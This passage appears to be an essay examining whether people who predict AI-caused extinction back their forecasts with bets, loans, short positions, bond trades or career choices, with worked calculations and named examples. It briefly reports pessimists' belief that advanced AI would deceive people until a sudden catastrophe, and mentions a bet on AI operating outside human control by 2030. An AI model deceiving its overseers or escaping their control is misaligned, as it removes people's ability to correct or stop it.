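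Without an enforceable contract, the optimist has to trust the pessimist to repay, and a pessimist may have unusually little reason to do so. One commenter argued that someone who expects the world to end within a few years shouldn't care much about their reputation, and that someone who thinks money could help prevent extinction should spend it on that first. A reader of Caplan's blog suggested that Yudkowsky's reliability as a borrower might change with his view of AI. Colbourn rejected the argument, writing that he would not default even if he thought the world was 90% doomed, because sacrificing the common good for short-term gain was how humanity had got into this danger. Grilo trusted Colbourn partly because he expected the risk to look much the same in 2027, which would give Colbourn no new reason to break his promise.

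The possibility of default also makes the bet less informative. Suppose a pessimist has a *p* of 15% but secretly thinks there is a 30% chance he won't pay if the world survives. He then puts his chance of repaying at 0.85 × 0.7, or just under 60%. At a 5% return, he should accept Grilo's terms, as should an honest borrower with a *p* of just over 40%.

### Few bets and small stakes

Caplan wrote in 2026 that Yudkowsky had "legions of disciples" but that nobody before Colbourn had tried to make the same bet with him. But Colbourn said in 2024 that he had already tried and failed to interest Caplan, and he asked Grilo's readers to pass the offer on. Caplan may never have seen the offer. If at least one pessimist was trying to reach him, though, the absence of bets in his records is weaker evidence that pessimists are unwilling to bet.

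Optimists have also been slow to accept bets. Before agreeing terms with Grilo, Colbourn had spent nearly a year offering on X to take up to $250,000 and pay back double in five years. One person had accepted, for about $30. The return was about 15% a year after inflation, so people with low estimates of the risk who held back presumably doubted that he would pay, or had never heard of him. After the Grilo bet became public, Colbourn received offers of $10,000 or more, and one person was willing to go to six figures. Most offers came from people in the effective altruism movement, many of whom take the danger from AI seriously. Colbourn would have preferred an opponent who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible.

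Most pessimists should refuse terms like Colbourn's anyway. If someone wants to spend the money now and has no cheaper source of it, the highest annual interest rate they should accept is (1 + *r*)/(1 − *h*) − 1, where *r* is the return available elsewhere and *h* is their estimate of the annual chance of extinction. This is slightly more than *r* + *h*. If *r* is 5%, a person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% over ten years, the low end of Hubinger's estimate, should pay at most about 6.1% a year, compared with 5% for a person who sees no danger. Bank rates vary between borrowers by much more than this difference, so a prepaid bet can't distinguish a middle estimate from a low one.

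Even a high estimate of extinction risk may not justify borrowing on the terms that Colbourn accepted, which double the debt in 3.7 years, an interest rate of about 21% a year. Someone who puts extinction at 50% within ten years, with the risk spread evenly, should pay no more than about 12.5% and so should turn those terms down. Soares could turn them down without contradicting himself, unless he expects most of the danger to come before 2028. Bloom's festival professor could not, because someone who puts extinction at 99% within ten years should be willing to borrow at up to about 67% a year.

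*You can't really bet on doom* gives timing as another reason to refuse. In a prepaid bet, a pessimist still has to pay if the catastrophe comes two years after the deadline. Colbourn said he had made an exception on the date to get the Grilo bet agreed, and would have been more comfortable with five years.

Because the sums are small, people may have other motives for betting. Caplan's $250 is trivial to Colbourn, who in 2024 expected to be worth between $500,000 and $100 million by 2027. Another reader of Caplan's blog mocked the idea of proving one's sincerity on the most important questions of the day with an amount too small to notice. A commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, which concerns a different wager, called small bets a source of "cheap signaling" and argued that larger ones force people to take more care. The €20,000 owed to Grilo is a more substantial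 amount, but half of it had already gone to a cause Colbourn supports.

Colbourn agreed that signaling was his major motive. He wanted to show how seriously he took the danger, and hoped the attention would lead even one more person to do the same. A critic in the discussion thought it slightly bad for people to make losing bets in public, present them as statements of belief and hope to recover the loss in publicity for their cause. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money. But because he valued the publicity, the bet can't reveal his exact probability. If he thought the attention was worth €3,000 to his cause, he in effect received €13,000 and, assuming a 5% return, would break even at a probability of about 22%. His willingness to bet €20,000 is good evidence that he cares about stopping AI and fair evidence that he thinks the danger is near, but it does not confirm his 50% estimate.

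A better test would make the offer privately, as economists once did with followers of Harold Camping, a preacher who had predicted the date of the end of the world. Researchers could vary the repayment to find where each person refuses, and offer the same terms to people with low estimates to learn how much of the willingness to accept is ordinary demand for credit. Yudkowsky once accepted much longer odds than Caplan gave him. A commenter on Caplan's post said that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would get $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone built superintelligent AI that was not aligned with human values and the world survived it. If Yudkowsky expected to pay twenty years later and could earn 5% a year meanwhile, he would expect to lose money unless he put the chance of that outcome below about 2.7%. But he could have put it that low because he expected such AI to kill everyone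 or because he expected nobody to build it.

### Bets that pay out in a surviving world

Since money is useless after extinction, some people bet on events that would leave both sides alive. Caplan sets out the terms of one such bet in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if, in any year before the end of 2044, the world economy is plausibly four times its 2024 size or no more than half that size. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Caplan is the judge and has promised to count unusual output, such as machines that AI systems build in space for their own purposes.

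If a dollar is always worth the same to Karnofsky, he breaks even at a probability of one in six, or 17%. But he is betting that the world will become either much richer or much poorer, which would change what a dollar is worth to him. Suppose his income rises and falls with the world economy and his satisfaction is logarithmic in income. In a world four times as rich, a dollar would be worth a quarter as much to him, so if he expected only that outcome, he would need a probability of 44%. In a world half as rich, a dollar would be worth twice as much, and 9% would be enough. Accepting the bet shows that he takes radical change seriously, but he hasn't decided whether it will be good or bad. He also couldn't collect after extinction, because no money changes hands if either man dies before the result is clear.

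A bet agreed in August 2026 involves much larger sums. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms on which the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted American output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within any one-year period up to the end of 2033. Because growth is measured from the peak, an ordinary recovery from a recession doesn't count. The terms exclude AI systems from the population, even if official statistics someday include them. The two sides put no money in escrow and rely on each other's reputations.

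The odds imply a 20% chance of explosive growth, assuming everyone survives to settle the bet. Suppose one of the three thinks there is a 25% chance that AI kills everyone before either side has won. He would lose nothing on the bet in that case, so he needs only a 15% chance of explosive growth to break even. Another participant who sees no risk of extinction needs 20%. Both should accept if they put the chance of explosive growth at 25%, even though their p(doom) differs. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other catastrophic risks, which suggests that he thinks money for safety would still be useful in a booming economy.

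People also bet on timelines. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a question on the play-money prediction site Manifold, concerns two forecasters who bet that AI would reach at most one of a list of milestones by the end of 2025. The list included a robot that could reliably empty a dishwasher at close to human speed, and Tesla cars that made less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. One of the two later wrote that they would very probably lose. The bet was a useful test of how fast they expected AI to improve, but not of whether they expected a catastrophe, because someone who expects superhuman AI in 2028 and a wonderful life afterwards would take the same side as someone who expects to be dead by 2029.

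Bets on when advanced AI will arrive share some of the problems of survival bets. If a very capable AI arrived in 2027 but its abilities became clear only in 2030, someone who bet that it wouldn't arrive before 2029 might collect despite being wrong. Many bets depend on a forecasting website to declare the winner, and the site could close or change its question. One LessWrong user who expects advanced AI soon considers money nearly worthless once it is too late to influence events, so prefers a cheap loan to any bet, even one that pays in advance.

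Policy bets are a cleverer substitute. A pessimist could bet that the United States will halt the building of data centers because she thinks a halt would make survival more likely. Suppose she gives the halt a 20% chance, and thinks she has an 80% chance of surviving if it happens and a 40% chance if it doesn't. If she keeps her money, she has a 48% chance of living to use it (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4). If she buys a share that pays $1 if the halt happens, she has a 16% chance of living to spend the dollar (0.2 × 0.8). She should pay up to 16/48 of a dollar, or about 33 cents, for the share. A bettor who also gives the halt a 20% chance, but doesn't take her own survival into account, would buy it only below 20 cents.

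She gains from this because she loses mostly in worlds where she would have little use for the money. But an observer who sees only that she paid 33 cents cannot tell whether she is more hopeful than others about Congress or more worried about AI. A campaigner might need the money more if a law narrowly failed and another attempt was possible than after a successful halt. Her bet would also give whoever took the other side a financial reason to oppose the policy.

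Some bets on nearer events would test a pessimist's expectations more directly. One person offered to bet that an AI would be operating independently of human control by 2030, and that AI would be killing more than one person per 100 million by 2050. Such bets come closest to Yudkowsky's test of asking what someone expects to see. A pessimist who kept losing them would have a reason to revise the forecast, and others would have reason to pay more attention to one who kept winning. These bets are still an imperfect test of beliefs about extinction, because someone could expect AI to kill many people without causing extinction, as Gary Marcus does, or expect extinction to come without warning.

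### Play-money markets on extinction

Prediction sites such as Manifold let users trade shares in the answers to questions, and readers often treat the price as a probability. For the question "Will AI kill everyone by 2030?", a YES or NO share pays one unit of play money if that answer is correct. If the answer is yes, no trader will be alive to collect, so only traders who hold NO shares can ever receive a payout.

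Consider a trader who wants only to increase her balance. She can spend her play money on NO shares or on other questions where it would grow at a rate *r*. If everyone dies, both choices are worthless, so the probability of extinction drops out of the comparison. She keeps buying NO shares until YES costs

1 − 1/(1 + *r*)^*T*.

With three years to go, a trader would price YES at 14% if she could earn 5% a year elsewhere, and at 42% if she could earn 20%. Her price would be the same whether she thought extinction impossible or nearly certain. Manifold has also lent traders play money without interest, which removes much of the cost of holding NO shares for years and pushes the YES price closer to zero.

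Actual traders don't all behave like this. Some buy YES shares to register their concern, since they lose only play money, and others buy NO shares for an easy profit. The price depends partly on how many traders are in each group. Questions about other events after 2030 have a milder version of the same flaw, because traders can ignore every future in which they don't live to see the answer. The creator of one such question argued that this barely affects the price, since most people on the site don't expect the world to end by then. If most of them did, the price would reflect only what they expected to happen if the world survived.

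## Borrowing, short selling and asset prices

Someone who expects a catastrophe can act on the forecast without finding an opponent like Grilo, because banks lend to people with steady incomes and brokers let customers bet on a crash. When Caplan announced his 2026 bet with Colbourn, he said that anyone who took the forecast seriously would obviously borrow massively to enjoy their final years, but that he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be doing so. Cowen asks why pessimists don't bet on falling markets. Some economists argue that interest rates would be much higher if investors in general expected AI to transform or destroy the world soon.

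### Borrowing for the final years

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who study how expectations about AI should affect interest rates, give the extreme example of someone who believes there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year. That person should want to borrow at any interest rate below 100%.

Hardly anyone expects extinction that soon. Suppose a worker has no savings, earns $60,000 a year and can borrow at 10% a year after inflation, repaying everything after five years. The calculation uses two periods, the five years before repayment and the five years after it. It assumes that her satisfaction is logarithmic in her spending and that in a safe world she would borrow only at 5% or less. If she puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, with the risk spread evenly, she should borrow nothing. At 50%, she should borrow about $13,000, less than three months' pay. On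 the same salary, Bloom's professor, at 99%, should borrow about $151,000. Caplan's challenge is therefore fair to the professor, but not to people with middle estimates.

The professor would owe about $243,000 when the loan came due. If the world survived, he would have about $57,000 to live on for the next five years. He could regret the loan even if he were right about extinction, because if extinction came in the twelfth year, he would have spent five of his last seven years in poverty.

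He might not find a lender, because few banks would lend two and a half years' pay without a house as security. Most personal loans also require monthly repayments from the start, so the borrower has the use of only about half the money on average.

People with savings can spend those instead, which is cheaper than borrowing. Kokotajlo and Aella told Business Insider they were running down their savings, which is roughly what Caplan recommends, but a search for massive borrowers would miss them. It would also miss a pessimist who could afford to buy a house outright but takes a 30-year mortgage and spends the cash, because her mortgage would look ordinary.

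### Betting on a crash

Cowen set out his challenge in *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He suggested that pessimists short some markets or "go long volatility" by buying contracts that gain value when prices swing sharply. To short a share, an investor borrows it, sells it, and later buys one to give back. If she shorts 100 shares at $100 each and the price falls to $60, she gains $4,000. If it rises to $300, she loses $20,000. As the price rises, her broker will demand more cash and close the position if she can't provide it.

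A short seller gains from a catastrophe only if prices fall beforehand, while she still holds her position and has time to use the money. Suppose she correctly predicts that AI will kill everyone in 2034. If fear of AI halves share prices in 2032, she has two years to spend her profit. If shares triple first and then halve, they are still 50% above the price at which she sold, so she loses money even though she foresaw both the crash and the catastrophe. She also loses money if prices keep rising until the catastrophe.

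Cowen's later advice avoids much of this danger. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he recommended spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options while keeping everything else in ordinary investments. A put is the right to sell something at a fixed price until a set date, so its buyer cannot lose more than she paid for it. He had in mind cheap puts that pay out only after a very large fall in prices.

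Suppose, with invented prices, that a share index stands at 100 and a one-year right to sell it at 60 costs 50 cents. A pessimist buys 10,000 of these rights for $5,000. If the index is at 40 when they expire, she collects $200,000. If it is at 70, she gets nothing. Each year she spends another $5,000 on new rights to sell at 60% of the index's current level, so a boom before the crash does not ruin her as it would ruin a short seller. If no crash comes in ten years, she has lost $50,000. If she then stops buying and the catastrophe comes in the eleventh year, she has still lost that money, even though her forecast was right.

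Sellers of puts, like other insurers, usually charge more than they expect to pay out. If ordinary crashes return on average $3,000 of each $5,000 a buyer spends, the puts are worth buying only if AI adds at least a 1% chance each year of a crash from which she can profit. Someone who estimates a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, or about 6.7% a year, should buy if she thinks at least 15% of possible catastrophes would begin with such a crash. If she estimates a 10% chance within ten years, nearly all of them would have to begin that way, unless she also expects AI to cause lesser disasters that frighten investors.

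Pessimists and Cowen disagree about how much warning there would be. At a conference in Berkeley, many pessimists told him that the end would come as a complete surprise because advanced AI would deceive people. He replied that, by their own prediction, no event or argument before then would persuade any more investors, and asked why anyone should be persuaded now. This is a strong objection to someone who expects no warning. But investors can become more worried without share prices falling. If they expect profits to soar until an AI turns on its owners, they have good reason to hold their shares in the meantime.

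The journalist Tom Chivers gave Cowen a different answer. He thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea, and he sees a smaller risk that it will kill everyone, which would make shorting pointless. Cowen replied that most bad scenarios include earlier disasters, when people who own puts could collect. He suspects that worried people don't buy puts because, deep down, they sense that AI won't be so bad.

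Cowen's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) lists ten replies he considers mistaken, including "But I don't know when the world is going to end!" He had never heard anyone promise to study finance and look for a workable way to short the market, or say they would wait for AI to become good enough to show them how. He has a point about timing, since someone who renews her put options every year doesn't need an exact date. But she needs to know roughly how many years she can afford to keep buying them, and a person with $20,000 in savings could not follow his advice for long.

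Cowen also argues that shorts "reveal your true soul", whereas shares bought in hope of a boom are easy bets because they tend to earn a normal return even if the owner's theory is wrong. He is right that an investor who loses money every year for a forecast is making a sacrifice. But the people with the most obvious reason to short AI companies are those who think AI is overhyped, so an observer would probably take someone with a large short position in Nvidia for an AI skeptic, not for someone who expected AI to kill everyone. A pessimist without puts is also hard to distinguish from everyone else, since few people of any opinion own them.

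### Pessimists who own AI shares

In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) answered Cowen from his own experience. Most of the investment advice he had heard from people worried about AI safety was optimistic, such as buying Nvidia shares, which he did at a profit. Some of them recommended buying large amounts of call options on index funds, which pay off if the stock market rises quickly. He thinks these people expect AI to advance rapidly and believe it might then cause extinction, and that the first belief matters more to an investor. His account is evidence that such people exist, but he doesn't name them or say how much they invested or how likely they think extinction is.

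Holding AI shares can be consistent with a high stated probability of AI catastrophe. Suppose a woman puts extinction at 60%, a boom that multiplies the value of AI shares by five at 30%, and a bust in which they lose 70% of their value at 10%. Her choice of investments matters only if humanity survives, and in that case a boom is three times as likely as a bust. On average, her shares would then be worth about 3.8 times what she paid. A man who sees no risk of extinction and puts a boom at 75% and a bust at 25% would expect the same return, so nobody could tell the two apart from their portfolios.

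Fear of losing her job would give her another reason to buy. In Chen's model, AI shares pay more after a breakthrough that leaves the typical household poorer, so investors value them as partial insurance. With a 1% yearly chance of a breakthrough, AI shares in the model cost roughly twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. A higher risk of extinction narrows this gap, because the insurance is worthless if nobody survives.

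The woman's reasoning depends on the catastrophe being sudden. *You can't really bet on doom* points out that if AI causes significant harm gradually, AI companies will probably suffer, and betting against Nvidia would make sense. A law that halted AI development could also lower their share prices. If someone expected mounting accidents and a political backlash, putting all her savings into Nvidia would therefore be harder to reconcile with her beliefs.

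### The argument from interest rates

In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that expecting either extinction or explosive growth should raise long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation). Both expectations discourage saving, and when people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract money.

Economists summarize this in a formula called the Ramsey rule. With the risk of extinction written separately, it is

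*r* = *ρ* + *h* + *σg*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is ordinary impatience, *h* is the annual hazard of extinction, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how much people dislike having more to spend in some years than in others. Suppose impatience is 1%, *σ* is 1 and growth is 2%. Without any danger, the interest rate is 3%. If investors generally came to expect a 50% chance of extinction per decade, it would rise to about 9.7%. If they expected no danger but growth of 30% a year, it would be 31%.

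The real interest rate on 30-year American government debt was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues estimated what forecasts of AI would imply for this rate, using a more detailed model in which transformative AI had a 2% to 4% chance of arriving each year. Its arrival would bring a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of 30% growth. The model gave a 30-year rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if AI never transformed the economy. Raising the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% increased the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Even if the argument is correct, interest rates are therefore much better evidence of when investors expect powerful AI than of whether they fear it.

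The formula is better supported for growth than for extinction. In data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth, though the observations overlap and many other things were changing. Chow and colleagues found essentially no direct evidence on extinction risk and relied on studies of individual mortality. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies show that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but the patients had medical results, while bond investors have only a disputed forecast.

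Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors are right and transformative AI is probably decades away, or investors are wrong and bonds are badly mispriced. If bonds are mispriced, anyone who recognizes the error could borrow cheaply, for example to pay for AI safety work, or bet that interest rates will rise. Bond prices fall when rates rise. A fund of long-term bonds that loses about 20% for each percentage-point increase would lose roughly 60% if rates rose by three points.

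Chow, Halperin and Mazlish did not favor stock prices as a measure. In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, they point out that extinction makes shares worthless, that governments might seize a successful AI company's profits, and that the winning company might not be publicly traded. Growth can also lower share prices if it leads investors to discount future profits more heavily. An investor who discounts future profits at 5% a year would pay $200 for a company that earns $10 a year forever. If its profits tripled but she discounted them at 20%, she would pay only $150.

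### Can anyone profit by correcting the price?

Critics object that informed investors cannot correct interest rates that fail to reflect the risk of catastrophe. A trader who knew for certain that the world would end in 2035 could bet on higher rates, but she would gain only if other investors became convinced in time. Otherwise, her capital would stay tied up in the bet until it was worthless. She could sell her position early, but a buyer who knew what she knew would face the same problem, and whoever held it last would get nothing. If she spent her money instead, her spending would be far too small to affect interest rates. Perhaps tens of millions of people would have to save less to move them. If so, interest rates reflect the beliefs of ordinary savers more than those of the best-informed investors.

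Chow and colleagues had accepted in their post that the market might never correct itself if AI killed everyone overnight. But they argued that anyone who refuses to bet for that reason must both expect a sudden takeover and doubt that competition among investors would bring the danger into prices beforehand. They added that borrowing makes sense even without a correction, because the borrower gets the money immediately. That is good advice for the borrower, but one person's borrowing moves the interest rate no more than her spending does. Their first argument is stronger, though it depends on whether there would be warning of a catastrophe, which is also where Cowen and the pessimists disagree.

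One reader of the post also suspected that hardly any bond traders had a probability of transformative AI in mind. Another said that nobody at the trading firm Jane Street bets the firm's money on interest rates for years at a time. Others replied that arguments about AI were already public and that investors who ignored them would be missing out on large profits.

### Later evidence

In a later academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish added inflation forecasts from 89 countries and used patents to isolate changes in expected growth. They again found that higher expected growth raises long-term real rates. In a Mercatus Center podcast recorded on March 31, 2026, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said the 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years.

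That is about 1.2 percentage points more than at the end of 2022, whereas a widespread belief in a 50% chance of extinction per decade should add 6.7. Halperin thinks the rise since the pandemic probably comes mostly from efforts to fight inflation and partly from companies borrowing to build data centers. He concludes that investors are not expecting growth of 30% a year soon, but he thinks it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5%. Anyone who had shorted long-term bonds at the end of 2022 would have gained from the rise, whether or not AI contributed to it.

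Economists also disagree about whether the prospect of transformative AI raises or lowers interest rates. Maresca's 2025 model, in which households compete to own future AI labor, predicts that rates will rise before transformative AI arrives. In the model from his later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. If the second model is right, low rates are not evidence that investors expect AI to change little.

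The July 2026 revision of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how investors reacted to major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI on 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on American government bonds, the interest rates investors earn by holding them, fell around these dates by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for weeks. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Yields barely changed around the other 13.

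The Ramsey rule implies the opposite if a better model makes extinction or explosive growth seem closer. For Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model to explain the result, the average release must have reduced investors' estimate of the annual chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 percentage points, or nearly 3 points over all 30 releases. Investors are unlikely to have become so much less worried, or so much less hopeful, each time AI improved. A drop in expected growth could also explain the result, but the drop would have to be large too.

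Andrews and Farboodi tested whether the chance of extinction alone could explain the fall. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one that mature on the same day would both be worthless after extinction. A change in the probability of extinction should therefore change both prices by the same proportion, leaving their ratio unchanged. The ratio did change for bonds maturing in nine years or more, although the evidence was only marginally significant. This suggests that something else, possibly lower expected inflation, contributed to the fall.

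Good news about AI could also lower yields by making wealthy investors richer, since they save much of what they gain. Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron offer another explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, which is that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern around the releases in the price of insurance against an American default, which gives this explanation little support. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Investors seem to react to AI news, but nobody has yet shown that they are reacting to the chance of extinction.

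### One speaker in a large market

A market price combines the views of many investors, roughly in proportion to their wealth. Suppose people who own 1% of all wealth expect a 50% chance of extinction per decade, while everyone else sees no danger. By this rough estimate, they would raise the interest rate by less than 0.07 percentage points. Ordinary economic news could easily hide a change that small, so they could all be sincere, and have stopped saving, without anyone noticing an effect on the bond market.

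Someone who trusts investors to notice such dangers may still see low interest rates as a reason to doubt a pessimist's forecast. But low rates show only that the pessimist disagrees with most investors, which she would probably admit. Her own investments would be better evidence of whether she means what she says, though even those can be ambiguous. Chow and colleagues report that Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who has warned about losing control of superintelligence, wrote publicly that he was shorting 30-year government bonds. That suggests he was willing to risk money on a forecast, but the position would gain if interest rates rose, whether because investors expected extinction, an economic boom or more inflation.

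## Career choices

Christiano's career, like his bet against government bonds, offers some evidence of what he believes. Despite his warning about superintelligence, he returned to OpenAI in September 2026 to join its board. Readers could take his return as a sign that he is very worried or that he isn't, depending on whether they admire or doubt him. Careers have advantages over bets as evidence, because people put far more of their lives into a job than into any wager, and their pay doesn't depend on anyone surviving a catastrophe.

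### Moves that depend on the forecast

A self-interested researcher at an AI laboratory who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within ten years, whatever she does, has no reason to resign, because she can spend her salary as she earns it. Her forecast should discourage her from work whose rewards come late. A forecast of a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, with the same risk each year, implies a 92% chance of living through eight years of medical training. At 50% the chance is 57%, and at 99% it is 2.5%. By this reasoning, if Bloom's professor had a daughter starting medical school, he should advise her to leave.

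Suppose someone who wants to protect others could remove one millionth of the risk of extinction by spending a whole career in AI safety. If the risk is 50%, that career saves 4,000 of the world's 8 billion people on average, and if the risk is 1%, it saves 80. The higher estimate gives fifty times as much reason to do the work, but 80 lives is still far more than most people save in their jobs, so someone with a low estimate could sensibly make the same choice. A very high estimate can weaken the motive. Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, according to Axios. Someone even more pessimistic, who thought that nothing could help, would have no altruistic reason to try.

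Whether someone should leave an AI laboratory depends on whether their presence there makes a catastrophe more or less likely. An observer therefore learns most about someone's beliefs from a career move that cuts their pay, brings little status and would be pointless if AI were harmless.

### What people gave up

Nate Soares's move from Google to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2014 comes close to that description. The institute was a small nonprofit working on a danger that few people took seriously. He gave up the difference between a Google engineer's pay and a nonprofit salary, which would total $1.8 million over twelve years if it were $150,000 a year (an invented figure). The forecast he gave in 2026 can't explain his decision in 2014. According to Gioino, his stated motive now is to do everything he can to stop a catastrophe he doesn't regard as inevitable.

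Geoffrey Hinton gave up much less when he left Google in 2023, because he was 75, an age at which most people have already retired. Neuron Makers, an online history, traces his alarm to the argument that many copies of a digital model can each study different data and then pool what they have learned by averaging their internal settings, which no group of humans can do. Hinton wrote when he left that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and added that the company had acted very responsibly. His estimate of the risk is a middle one. According to Zeteo, he told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction was reasonable. Retiring at 75 is poor evidence of that belief, but he has since spent years warning people about his own field, which is better evidence.

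Daniel Kokotajlo risked far more when he left OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Anyone who refused could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, thought this equity was probably worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he estimated that the equity would have made up at least 85% of his family's wealth.

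He said he had joined OpenAI hoping it would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, and had gradually lost trust in its leaders. In 2024 he told The New York Times that he saw a 70% chance of advanced AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity, but gave no date. OpenAI soon said it would not take equity from people who refused to sign, and he presumably kept his, since much of his money in 2025 came from equity. This doesn't weaken the evidence, which depends on what he expected to lose when he decided.

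Kokotajlo could have quit, signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement and kept his shares. He was willing to lose 85% of his family's net worth to stay free to criticize the company, and someone who cared about free speech but not about extinction might have made the same choice. His decision is still a fairly good costly signal of his beliefs, because the loss would have hurt him less than it would have hurt a skeptic, since he had stopped saving for retirement four years earlier.

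Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, aged 27, and said he was leaving the industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, so his work had made AI more capable rather than safer. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, a claim that includes a date but no probability. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but thought that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

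He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) collects other accounts in which his stay was shorter, but in those too he left before he owned any shares. Nolan reported that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Someone who had decided to leave but cared mainly about money would have waited for the shares to vest. Two months was about 4% of the time remaining for someone who expects the end by 2030, but 0.3% for a 27-year-old who expects to live to 85, so his impatience fits his forecast. Leaving early would also fit a wish to speak out before the share sale, when most people were paying attention.

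Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, which is a good answer to people who called his warning marketing. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which could have given him a motive to attack Anthropic, but his post also accused OpenAI's staff of taking the danger less seriously than Anthropic's.

### Other reasons to leave

According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus*, seven safety researchers left OpenAI in the six months to May 2024. Kokotajlo was one of them. Another, Ilya Sutskever, went on to found a new laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, so leaving a company over safety doesn't always mean giving up AI development. Anthropic's founders had also left OpenAI a few years earlier.

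Resignations continued in 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February with a letter saying that "the world is in peril", according to HCAMag's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'* (2026). OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned over a contract that let the Pentagon use Google's AI without restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance. That objection does not require believing that AI could cause extinction. Several other Google employees gave the same reason, and Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) adds that several top researchers left for competing laboratories, which suggests they had no objection to building AI. Using departures from AI companies to measure fear of AI would therefore include people who left for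 other reasons.

Students have less money to lose, but a degree takes years to pay off, so short timelines should affect their choices more. Forbes reported in 2025 that Alice Blair had taken permanent leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she was afraid she might not live to graduate. She went to work as a technical writer for Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. Other ambitious students leave elite universities to start AI companies, or because they expect AI to take the jobs they are training for and want to earn while they can. All of these students have short timelines, but only some of them expect a catastrophe, so an observer can't infer that expectation from the decision to leave.

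### The case for staying

Critics find it harder to understand people who give middle or high estimates and keep building the technology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has said about 20%. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reacted to Coxon's resignation by calling for "extreme caution". Nolan reported that OpenAI had by then begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

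Amodei told CBS News that "we need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026), and told CNN the same day that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But he had just published an essay saying that pacing AI development did not mean halting model training, whereas Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. According to Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026), Amodei said in December that he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

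His condition follows from the reasoning that Coxon described inside Anthropic, that no rival would act as responsibly, so careful people need to be in front and can only stay there by building advanced models themselves. Individual employees can add that the company would soon replace them if they left. One commenter on *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a post that urges laboratory staff to resign, put the chance that AI kills everyone above 50% but still argued for staying, because a replacement would probably be almost as good at the research and care much less about the danger. The commenter also hoped that worried employees would still be there when many of them could press their bosses for a pause.

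Samuel Marks gives a simpler reason for working at Anthropic. Writing in a personal capacity, he said he does safety research there because he hopes it will make extinction less likely. This reason is stronger for him than it would have been for Coxon, because useful work may be lost when a safety researcher resigns, whereas a pretraining researcher's argument for staying depends on the AI race.

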